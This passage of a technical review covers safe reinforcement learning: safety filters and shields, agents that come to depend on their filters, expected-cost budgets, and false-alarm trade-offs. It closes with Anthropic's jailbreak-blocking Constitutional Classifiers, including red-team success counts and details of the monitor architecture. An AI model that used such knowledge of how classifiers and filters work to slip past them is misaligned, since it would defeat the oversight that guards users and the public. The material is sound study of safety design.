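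Recording the filter's corrected action in place of the agent's proposal worked badly with PPO, which assumes that the agent chose every action it learns from. In 2D docking with the formula-based filter, agents trained this way never docked, and the filter overrode them on almost every step. PPO agents trained the same way on the pendulum kept it up for the full 200 steps with the filter and for about 65 without it. SAC, which can learn from actions other than its own, did not have this problem with the pendulum. However, it rarely docked under any crediting rule, and Hamilton and colleagues suspect that this was partly because of the reward values, which the designers had chosen with PPO in mind.

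Even in the groups that showed dependence, some agents did not depend on the filter. Since the agents in a group differed only in their random seeds, a team that trains one agent cannot infer from someone else's experiment whether that agent depends on the filter. It has to test the agent in a simulator with the filter off. Hamilton and colleagues left open how the size of the penalty affects dependence.

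### How large the penalty has to be

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested several penalty sizes on a simulated drone. Their agents trained with a predictive filter and lost reward in proportion to the square of its correction to their proposed action, so the penalty was small for slightly unsafe proposals and large for very unsafe ones. Each episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

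The drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the region it was allowed to enter, so the reward encouraged it to cross the limit. The table gives the average return, out of a possible 250, over five training runs for each penalty weight.

| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
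| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weight of 1, the agent did best with the filter and was almost useless without it. With a weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the average return but more than tripled the variation in results. A weight of 100 made the agent somewhat worse at the task.

Every agent broke the limits when it flew without the filter, though agents trained with a heavier penalty did so less often. With the filter on, there were no violations in the tests. An agent can therefore perform well without the filter and still be unsafe. At a penalty weight of 10, an engineer who looked only at the return would see no reason to keep the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues concluded that the filter should stay even if the agent has trained with a penalty.

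### Training an agent to do without its filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid robot to operate without a filter after training, because a filter would have to keep up with the robot's controller on limited hardware and rely on noisy estimates of the robot's position. They used a barrier function to filter the agent's actions only during training. They also penalised the agent for proposing actions that broke the barrier condition, and for the distance between its proposed action and the filter's correction.

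They compared four kinds of training on a simple task, in which a simulated point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the percentage of successes in 1,000 random test environments. Agents that had trained without the filter ran without it in every test.

| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
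| Penalty only | | 91.9 |
| Neither | | 51.4 |

An agent trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent trained with no protection, presumably because it had learned to head straight for the goal and rely on the filter to avoid obstacles.

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the avoidance that persisted. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 per cent is eight environments in 1,000, which could easily be chance. In a version with random disturbances to the motion, the gap was wider, at 91.7 against 87.6 per cent. The filter mainly made training safer and faster.

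Yang and colleagues then trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs up to 30 centimetres high, while a robot trained without their method caught its feet on them and stumbled. These were demonstrations, and the researchers gave no success rates for the real robot.

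They also proved a bound on how fast the safety margin can shrink in a simulation that advances in small steps. The proof assumes that a safe controller chooses every action, as the filter does in training. It does not cover the agent alone, because nothing forces the trained network to satisfy the barrier condition. The evidence that the agent is safe without its filter is therefore the 92.7 per cent measured in one kind of environment. Even 1,000 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, and would be no evidence about kinds of obstacle absent from the tests.

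Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, withdrew the filter gradually. Their wheeled robot had to reach a goal in a small arena with one obstacle. Whenever the robot was close to the obstacle, it carried out a blend of two actions:

a = β × a_filter + (1 − β) × a_agent

The weight β fell linearly over 5 million training steps until the agent had sole control. The experiment compared this schedule with training under a constant filter, with a penalty alone, and with neither, using ten random seeds for each.

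When the filter stayed on throughout training, the agent learned to reach the goal, but it drove through the obstacle when the filter was off. Its estimates of future reward were high even for positions inside the obstacle. When the filter was gradually withdrawn, the agent first learned to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle. By the end it earned the maximum reward without the filter. It also learned to get out of the obstacle after a collision. On a real robot, ten trajectories closely matched the simulated ones.

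Guerrier and colleagues' agent failed to learn either part of the task with only a penalty, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiment a penalty alone nearly matched the full method. The difference may come from the task reward. Yang and colleagues rewarded their agent for progress towards the goal, while Guerrier and colleagues rewarded theirs only for reaching it. Without the filter to steer it past the obstacle, their agent seldom reached the goal and got the reward.

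Gradual withdrawal defeats the main purpose of a blocker, because a blend of a safe and an unsafe action may be unsafe. In the earlier example of a cart rolling towards a ledge, the agent proposed to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the barrier filter required it to brake at 1 m/s². With β at 0.5, the two accelerations would cancel and the cart would coast, which breaks the barrier condition. Guerrier and colleagues attribute the agent's ability to recover from collisions to its growing exposure to the obstacle as the filter withdrew. Such exposure is acceptable in a simulator or with a slow robot and a soft obstacle, but not if a collision would be a catastrophe.

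The robot hand that Yin and colleagues trained in 2026 avoided this problem by learning from a human operator's takeovers instead, but without those takeovers it still sometimes dropped objects or left its workspace.

### The case for keeping the same filter

An agent's dependence on its filter is a fault if engineers intend to deploy the agent alone, but not necessarily if they intend to deploy both. Hamilton and colleagues judged each training method by how well the agent did without the filter, while Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues judged it by how well the agent and filter did together. By the second standard, an agent that needs its filter has adapted to the system in which it will work.

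Drone agents scored lower when the filter was added or removed after training, because they then had to fly a different system from the one they had learned to fly. Agents trained without a filter or a penalty scored 222.1 without the filter and 200.2 with it. Those trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 scored 214.1 with the filter and 31.2 without it. Training with the filter also required less experience, because the agent never visited states that the filter blocked. With filtered actions and safe starting states, agents reached 80 per cent of their final return about ten times sooner, although each training step took five times as long.

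In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the same filter in both training and deployment. They argue that when one agent is trained both to be safe and to win, the two goals interfere and the agent tends to become either timid or reckless, which an opponent can exploit. They therefore train the filter first, against a simulated adversary that tries to force the robot into failure. They then train the agent to win with the filter in place, and deploy the two together. The agent needs no penalty for interventions, so there is no penalty weight to tune.

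They also proved a theorem for two-player games in which each player has a perfect filter, one that stops every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. If the two agents reach a *Nash equilibrium* of the filtered game, meaning neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, then their filtered behaviour is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are restricted to safe actions. To see why, suppose a player could gain by switching to another safe strategy. The filter would leave that strategy unchanged, so the player could make the same gain in the filtered game, and the original pair of strategies would not have been an equilibrium there.

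They tested the method on four-legged robots in a touchdown game on a field 5.2 metres by 3 metres. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In the symmetric version, where each robot tries to reach the other's line first, their agents won more often than agents from eight other safe reinforcement learning methods and were the hardest to exploit. The agents also held up against a human opponent on real robots. But the learned filter is not perfect, so the theorem does not strictly apply to these robots, nor does it cover opponents who are willing to act unsafely.

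An agent that is never penalized for interventions will use the filter heavily, and the filter can fail each time. In Hamilton and colleagues' 2D docking task, the formula-based filter intervened on about 242 steps per run for agents without a penalty and about one step per run for agents with one. If a filter misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000 and the misses are independent, the chance of a miss is about 2.4 per cent per run without the penalty and about 0.01 per cent with it.

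An agent can be trained to need the filter less even if the filter stays in place. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding the penalty made almost no difference to the success rate while the filter was running (99.0 per cent against 98.8). If the filter had failed, agents trained with the penalty would have succeeded in 92.7 per cent of the environments, and those trained without it in 38.7 per cent.

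## Forbidding actions compared with limiting expected cost

A blocker evaluates each action separately, so good behaviour elsewhere does not make a catastrophic action acceptable. Most research on safe reinforcement learning instead limits the average harm an agent causes. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call limiting expected total cost the most widely adopted approach in the field.

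### A budget for harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second signal to the ordinary one. Besides the reward r, each step has a cost c, such as 1 for every step a robot spends in a danger zone, and the engineers set a budget d. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the ways an episode could go. Engineers can add several costs, each with its own budget. If the problem is small and they know the model, a standard optimisation technique called linear programming finds the best policy. Larger problems need a learning method that handles reward and cost together.

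The *Lagrangian* method turns the budget into a penalty that adjusts itself. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average cost.
2. Change the policy to increase the reward minus ν times the cost, where ν is a number called the *multiplier*.
3. Replace ν with max(0, ν + α(average cost − d)), where α sets how fast the multiplier moves.

Suppose the budget is 25, α is 0.01 and the agent's average cost is 125. At that cost, the multiplier rises by 1 each round, which increases the penalty for costly behaviour. The agent stays over budget until the multiplier is large enough to bring the cost down to 25. The multiplier then stops rising, and it falls if the cost drops further.

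In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but assigned a cost for leaving a region smaller than the circle. Under a Lagrangian method, the robot stayed roughly within its cost limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the method could raise the multiplier, which is the weight on the cost. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit, but could greatly reduce its reward.

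Their own method, CPO, tries to stay within the budget at every update. It considers only policies close to the current one, because data from the current policy predict the reward and cost of similar policies fairly well. Among these, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the budget. If there is none, it ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as it can. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's expected cost is at most

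d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the policy can change in one update, and ε is the largest effect, in any state, that the new choice of actions has on expected future cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε, so an ε of 0.1 allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. CPO did much better than this in the experiments, keeping the cost close to the limit in every task, whereas the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it.

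### What the budget permits

Suppose a catastrophe costs 1,000 and nothing else costs anything. If the agent causes one catastrophe in every 1,000 episodes, its expected cost per episode is 1, ignoring the discount factor, so it meets a budget of 1. Over 100,000 episodes it will cause about 100 catastrophes without breaking its constraint. Oh and colleagues object to limiting expected cost because it can permit rare catastrophic failures in individual runs.

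Discounting can loosen the budget further. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 has a discounted cost of about 6.6 instead of 1,000. An agent that caused all its catastrophes at step 500 could cause one in about 15 per cent of its episodes and still meet a budget of 1.

Engineers could raise the cost of a catastrophe to a million, so that a budget of 1 allows only one catastrophe per million episodes. But the learning algorithm has to estimate the expected cost from the episodes it sees. Even if one episode in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, 98 per cent of batches of 20 episodes contain none. After each of these batches, the estimated cost is under budget, so the Lagrangian method lowers the penalty. It raises the penalty again only after the next catastrophe.

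The budget also need not hold during training. The Lagrangian method aims to meet it only at the end, and CPO meets it approximately.

A large fixed penalty in the reward has a related problem, since it is equivalent to a Lagrangian method with a fixed multiplier. With any finite penalty, the agent can still gain by risking a catastrophe if the risk is small enough. If a shortcut earns 5 more points than the safe route and the penalty for a catastrophe is 1,000 points, the agent gains by taking the shortcut whenever the risk is below 0.5 per cent. A higher penalty lowers that threshold, but it may also stop the agent from learning the task. When Achiam and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with a penalty weight of 1, it incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

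### Stricter requirements

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews many other ways to state a safety requirement and how they relate mathematically. The table applies five of them to the catastrophe that costs 1,000, assuming episodes of 1,000 steps, at most one catastrophe per episode and no discounting.

| Requirement | Catastrophes permitted in 100,000 episodes | What enforcing it takes |
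|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost of at most 1 | About 100 | An estimate of the policy's average cost |
| Expected cost of at most 0.001 at each step | About 100 | The expected cost of each action in each state |
| At most a 1 in 1,000 chance of any catastrophe in an episode | About 100 | The probabilities of the possible outcomes, or bounds on them |
| Average cost of at most 1 in the worst 1 per cent of episodes | About 1 | An estimate of how often the rarest outcomes occur and how bad they are |
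| No catastrophe, with probability one | 0 | Every outcome that each action could have |

**A limit at each step** stops the agent from using its whole cost budget at once. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a total budget d into a limit of d(1 − γ) per step, because a constant cost at that limit adds up to d after discounting. For a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.25. If the agent can predict the cost exactly, as it can with its own speed, a limit at each step can forbid every violation. But the limit does not by itself keep the agent out of unrecoverable states. For example, a cart rolling too fast to stop before a ledge is still on solid ground until it falls. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a method that aims to meet limits in every state with high probability. If no nearby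 policy meets them, the method takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing the violation, much as CPO does.

**A limit on the probability of any violation** counts episodes with a violation instead of adding up costs, so one step in a danger zone counts the same as fifty. This prevents an agent from offsetting a bad episode with many good ones. Using this limit makes no difference in the table, because a catastrophe that can happen only once per episode has an expected cost of exactly 1,000 times its probability. Enforcing the limit usually requires a model, and Heck and colleagues proved that even with an exact model, no shield can both always guarantee the limit and never interfere with a safe agent.

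**A limit on the worst tail** applies to the average cost of the worst episodes, called the *conditional value at risk*. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 and happens in one episode in 1,000, then a tenth of the worst 1 per cent of episodes end in catastrophe, and their average cost is 100. To bring that average down to 1, the agent can cause at most one catastrophe in 100,000 episodes. For an all-or-nothing harm, this is the same as making the expected-cost budget 100 times smaller. The tail limit is more useful when the harm varies in size, as in collisions at different speeds, since a moderate average can include a few very severe crashes. *TRC* (2023) describes a method that enforces a tail limit with small policy updates like those of CPO. Estimating the tail average takes many episodes, because only 20 in every 2,000 fall in the worst 1 per cent.

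**Satisfaction with probability one** forbids every action that could lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely, as an absolute shield does. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) expresses it as a budget of zero, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if they never occur. A learning algorithm cannot confirm from samples that the average cost is zero, because a batch of episodes will usually contain no catastrophe even when there is a small risk of one. A budget of zero also means that the multiplier in the Lagrangian method can never fall, because the average cost is never below the budget. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent is unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the agent stays too cautious.

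### Violations in the benchmarks

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is now the most widely used benchmark of this kind. The usual cost budget is 25 per episode. If a task assigns a cost of 1 to each step above a speed limit, a robot can speed on almost 25 steps of every episode and still count as safe.

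Tomilin and colleagues built a faster simulator, compared seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and found that no method was best in every case. They called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. A Lagrangian method was safe in 96 per cent of cases, and a method that subtracted the cost from the reward was safe in 50 per cent.

For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far the cost exceeded the budget during training on the easiest level. In a task where a humanoid robot had to walk below a speed limit, all four met the budget at the end, but three had exceeded it along the way. For one of those three, P3O, the average excess over all of training was larger than the budget. P3O also learned faster than the Lagrangian methods in five of the eight tasks. In two navigation tasks, every method clearly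 exceeded the budget. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero and counted the episodes without violations. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve at least 75 per cent of the cost reduction possible in one step, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. The table shows results after 20 million training steps on a task in which a simple robot must reach goals without touching hazards.

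| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, with PPO | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |

SB-TRPO was the only one of the four to earn a positive reward and avoid violations in most episodes, but almost a third of its episodes still had a violation. On easier tasks, 98 to 100 per cent of its episodes were free of violations. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and recommend adding safeguards when the agent is deployed.

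A smaller cost budget does not reliably make an agent safer. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), cutting a Lagrangian method's budget from 25 to 2 reduced its reward and made it less safe. But when Wagner and colleagues raised the budget from 0 to 15, the older methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and gained little reward.

Newer methods bring the average cost closer to zero. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average costs of at most 0.03 per episode for its method across 11 simulated tasks, each tested in 1,500 episodes. Several older methods had large violations in the same tests. If each violation costs 1, an average of 0.03 means about 45 violations in 1,500 episodes, which would be excellent for speeding but unacceptable for catastrophes.

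### A risk budget inside a shield

*ProSh* combines a budget with a check on every action. It gives each state a *risk budget*, the expected cost that the agent is still allowed to incur from there. At each step, the agent proposes a probability and a share of the budget for each action. A network called the *cost critic* estimates the lowest future cost that could follow each action, and the shield raises any share below this estimate.

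If the average share exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in a *backup action*, the one with the lowest estimated cost, until the average is within the budget. The next state's budget is the share of the action taken, adjusted up if the new state is riskier than expected and down if it is safer.

Suppose the budget is 1, and the agent always proposes an action with an estimated cost of 1,000. The backup action costs nothing. The shield then replaces the proposal with probability λ, where

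(1 − λ) × 1,000 + λ × 0 = 1

so λ is 0.999. The shield lets the catastrophic action through once in 1,000 times, exactly as the budget allows. An ordinary shield would always block it. *ProSh* is therefore a way to keep an agent to an expected-cost budget during training, and it allows the same rare catastrophes as any other expected-cost method.

Its guarantee also depends on the critic. If the initial budget x₀ covers the critic's estimate of the lowest possible cost, the agent's expected cost is at most

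x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any action in any state. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 200Δ. To keep it below 1, the critic must be accurate to within 0.005 everywhere, even where the true cost is 1,000. A blind spot like the one in Road Runner would make Δ enormous. Engineers can start with a smaller budget to leave a margin for the error, but they need to know how large the error is. The proof that the shield leaves room for the best policy within the budget covers only environments without randomness.

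In tests on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with budgets of 5 or 10 and three training runs each, *ProSh* stayed within the budget throughout training in the two speed-limit tasks, and after a few steps in the two tasks where the robot had to circle inside a boundary. In the two hardest tasks, it had much lower costs than four of the five methods it was compared with, though some runs may have exceeded the budget in one of these tasks. The fifth method was safer but earned almost no reward.

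### Choosing between a budget and a veto

An expected-cost method needs only a cost signal after the event, not a check on each action, so it works even when nobody can tell in advance which action will do harm. It suits harms that are frequent, small and worth trading against reward, such as battery use and wear, which Wagner and colleagues give as examples. It can also limit harm that builds up. A thousand hard landings may ruin a robot's legs even if no single landing is catastrophic, and a blocker that stops only catastrophic actions would allow them all.

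Another argument for limiting expected cost is that zero risk is sometimes impossible. Tomilin and colleagues contrast nuclear reactor control, which has no margin for error, with self-driving cars, which cannot be perfectly safe because pedestrians are unpredictable. A blocker that allows only actions certain to be safe may prevent such a car from driving at all.

A veto suits harms that no reward can offset, but only if the check is reliable. If an agent attempts one catastrophe per episode and its blocker misses one attempt in 1,000, the agent will cause about 100 catastrophes in 100,000 episodes, the same number as under the budget of 1.

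Engineers can combine a blocker with a cost budget. Suppose that training with a cost budget reduces the agent's catastrophic attempts to one in 1,000 episodes, and the blocker still misses one attempt in 1,000. The expected number of catastrophes in 100,000 episodes is then 0.1. This estimate is too low if training concentrates the remaining attempts on cases the blocker misses, as it did in Road Runner.

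## What blocking too much costs

A blocker that blocks every catastrophe can still be useless if it also blocks too many harmless actions. The rarer catastrophes are, the more its false alarms outnumber the catastrophes it prevents.

### False alarms when catastrophes are rare

Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 10 are catastrophic, and the blocker stops 1 per cent of the acceptable ones. It stops about 10,000 acceptable actions to catch at most 10 catastrophes, so at most about one veto in 1,000 is correct. A person who had to confirm every veto would soon stop expecting a real catastrophe.

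The Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues attempted about 6,000 catastrophes per million frames when it was new, and roughly ten per million after it had learned to avoid them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 38 per cent of the vetoes would be correct for the new agent, but only about 0.1 per cent for the trained one. As an agent learns, a growing share of the vetoes are therefore mistakes, even though the blocker hasn't changed. For half the vetoes to be correct at ten attempts per million, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 100,000.

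The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens after each one. They did little harm to the short stories in Ziegler and colleagues' work, because the language model could write another continuation. If every false alarm ended the task, a rate of 1 per cent per action would stop 63 per cent of 100-action tasks before they finished, assuming the false alarms were independent.

### Choosing the threshold

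Lowering a trained blocker's threshold, the score above which it stops an action, reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose a catastrophe costs M, a needless veto costs F, and an action has probability p of being catastrophic. Allowing it costs pM on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)F, so the blocker should stop the action when

p > F / (F + M)

If a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as a needless veto, the blocker should stop any action with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If no amount of reward could make up for a catastrophe, the threshold is zero, and the blocker should stop every action that carries any risk.

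Engineers can't simply use this number as the classifier's threshold, because the classifier's score depends on how common catastrophes were in its training data. Suppose that 1 in 166 training examples was catastrophic, and that a score of 0.5 correctly meant a 50% chance of catastrophe. If catastrophic actions later fall to 1 in 100,000 but look the same as before, a score of 0.5 means about a 1 in 600 chance of catastrophe.

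Saunders and colleagues therefore set the threshold by trial, starting very low and raising it until the agent could learn the game. This prioritizes avoiding missed catastrophes and uses the agent's progress to judge when false alarms are few enough. It works well if catastrophic and acceptable actions get clearly different scores. If their scores overlap, the first threshold that lets the agent learn may also let some catastrophes through.

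*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude language models from helping people make weapons. One checks the user's messages and the other checks Claude's answers. They are meant to guard against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a language model into giving out information its developers trained it to withhold.

They set limits on false alarms and then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs. This method limits the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate.

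A better classifier eases the trade-off between missing harm and blocking too much. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same false-alarm limit when they were larger or trained on more data.

### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues proved that under certain conditions a safety filter doesn't reduce the reward an agent can eventually earn. The main condition is that the filter is *perfect*, meaning it replaces every proposed action that could take the agent out of the safe set and changes no others.

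In the filtered environment, the value V of a state under the best policy satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)]

where φ(s, a) is the action the filter executes when the agent proposes a, and s′ is the state that follows. The filter executes only safe actions and leaves every safe proposal alone. As a runs through all possible actions, φ(s, a) therefore runs through exactly the safe ones. The maximum is the same as if the agent had chosen among safe actions only, so the best filtered policy earns as much as the best policy that never leaves the safe set. If the agent's learned policy falls short of the best in the filtered environment by some amount, it falls short of the best safe policy by no more than that.

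The proof assumes that:

- The filter is perfect and doesn't change.
- Every training episode starts inside the safe set.
- The environment and the rewards follow fixed rules, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter runs after training.

The result compares the agent with the best safe policy, so the agent still loses any extra reward it could get only by acting dangerously. The result also applies only at the end of learning, and an agent could take much longer to learn with a filter than without one.

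Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting a wall or any of four pillars. In Circle, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They compared two learned filters. One used a network's estimate of whether the current state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and allowed the proposal only if the car could come almost to a stop without hitting anything.

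Agents trained with the simulating filter committed no violations in any of the five training runs per task, each lasting 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. Agents trained with the network alone committed some, but fewer than agents trained with CPO or with an ordinary algorithm whose episodes ended at each violation. The filtered agents' final rewards matched or exceeded those of the other agents in both tasks. CPO caught up in Goal only after much more training.

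These violation counts exclude the 2 million steps used to prepare the filters, which is 13 to 20 times as many as the training they protected. The simulating filter was also imperfect, because it would block a safe action if its fallback could not stop the car in time. The experiments therefore show that an imperfect filter can do little harm to performance in two simple driving tasks, but they don't test how much harm a bad filter does.

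### Which assumptions real blockers break

If a filter blocks every unsafe action but also some safe ones, the same proof shows that the agent can still learn the best policy the filter allows. The agent loses the difference in reward between that policy and the best safe one. It loses nothing if the best safe policy uses no blocked actions, but it may lose the whole reward if it can't succeed without one.

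| Blocker | Assumption it breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on human vetoes | It makes misses and false alarms | Neither safety nor full reward is certain |
| Human overseer | Attention and reaction time vary | The agent learns in an environment that keeps changing |
| Shield with too broad a model | It blocks actions that are safe in reality | The agent may lose reward |
| Barrier function with a small α, or predictive filter with a short plan | It intervenes before the edge of the safe set | The agent may lose reward |
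| Shield recomputed as data arrives | The filter changes during training | The agent has to adapt after each change |
| Filter removed after training | Training and deployment differ | Neither guarantee applies |

The theorem requires the agent to avoid failure with certainty, so it doesn't cover shields that allow a small probability of disaster. Heck and colleagues proved that these shields can't in general be both safe and free of needless interference. Pessimistic shields stay safe but may interfere when they don't need to.

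### Effects on learning

A blocker can slow learning by keeping the agent away from informative experience. Hamilton and colleagues compared filters that switch to a backup controller at the last moment with barrier filters that correct the agent earlier and more gently. In their spacecraft-docking tasks, agents trained with barrier filters began to succeed earlier but needed more experience to reach high scores. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because early corrections keep the agent in familiar situations, so its data contain more near-duplicates, but they did not test this explanation separately. The results also varied between tasks, and with one of the barrier filters, agents in the three-dimensional task never improved.

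Blocking too much can also cause *chattering*, the jerky motion of an agent that keeps pushing against its filter's limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how sharply a simulated drone's motor commands changed from step to step. The table shows the results with the filter on, for agents trained in four ways.

| Training | Return out of 250 | Change in commands |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 |
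| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 4.7 |
| Filter, with a correction penalty weight of 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| Filter, with a correction penalty weight of 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 |

Returns varied by about 14 to 17 points within each group, so the differences in return are weak evidence. The chattering results are clearer. Much of the chattering came from adding a filter to an agent that had never learned about the limits, since even a small penalty without a filter removed most of it. Having the filter look two steps ahead instead of one also reduced chattering, with little extra computation.

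The pattern was similar on a real drone. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 263.5 out of 375 when the filter was added. Agents trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 scored 316.1. Agents trained with only a penalty for breaking limits scored 311.7, so most of the improvement did not require filtering during training.

Blocking can also speed up learning, as it did in the Atari games. In Circle, agents with the simulating filter learned much faster than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the reward for speed encourages the agent to drive towards the wall, so an unfiltered agent wastes a lot of experience on crashes. The effect was smaller in Goal, where the direct route to the target often avoids the obstacles.

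These gains are in steps of experience and don't include the time the filter takes to compute. In the drone simulation, training with the filter took about five times as long per step but reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, so it used about twice the computing time. In the more detailed simulator that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used to prepare for real flights, each step was already slow, and the filter added only about 14 per cent to the time. On a physical robot, where experience is expensive and crashes break things, needing fewer steps would usually matter more than the extra computing time.

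### When the task needs the blocked action

Blocking too much does the most harm when the blocker stops the one action that the task depends on. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, one of which is irreversible, such as cutting a cable, and the blocker always stops that step and no others. Its false-alarm rate on this task is only 0.1 per cent, but the agent always fails.

Rules against irreversible actions are especially likely to block too much. A rule that required every action to be reversible would stop surgeons from making incisions and builders from pouring concrete. The return rule for the Mars rover was a mild case of this problem, and the strict shield that never let the cart with unreliable brakes start was an extreme one.

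The Atari experiments came close to testing whether blocking too much hurts performance. Saunders and colleagues forbade the agent in Space Invaders to shoot its own barriers, which ruled out the useful strategy of shooting a narrow slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it. The rule did no measurable harm, because the learning algorithm didn't appear to use this strategy even when it was allowed. A more capable agent might have lost points.

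This suggests that a blocker could reduce performance more as agents improve, since better agents find more uses for actions that weaker ones never tried. That is conjecture, and the loss could instead shrink, because a better agent may find more ways around a restriction.

### What classifiers on deployed language models cost

Blocking too much matters commercially when a company puts a blocker on a product. Anthropic has published figures for its classifiers, which cover a narrow set of dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that language models write from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, while purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.

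Sharma and colleagues set their prototype's thresholds to favour safety, and it refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which they called impractical. They then lengthened the list of harmless topics, recalibrated the thresholds and added varied training data. The improved method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic with the same list of dangers. With a list limited to chemical weapons, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

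The cost and safety figures come from different systems. Paid testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. Nobody had attacked the cheaper versions by hand for thousands of hours, but they did well in automated tests, where the chemical-weapons version stopped over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers.

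The average also doesn't show how much the effect varies between users. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would get far more false alarms than a typical user.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the system's earlier drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They addressed this by checking in stages. A *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, reads the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed that activity. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier checks the conversation, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

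The probe's false alarms use extra computing time instead of causing refusals, so its threshold can be low. It passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier. In an earlier design, the first stage was a separate model about a third the size of the second. That first model checked all traffic and used about 77 per cent of the computing time, so replacing it with a probe saved most of the total.

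Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They hired people to attack each one and counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
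| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

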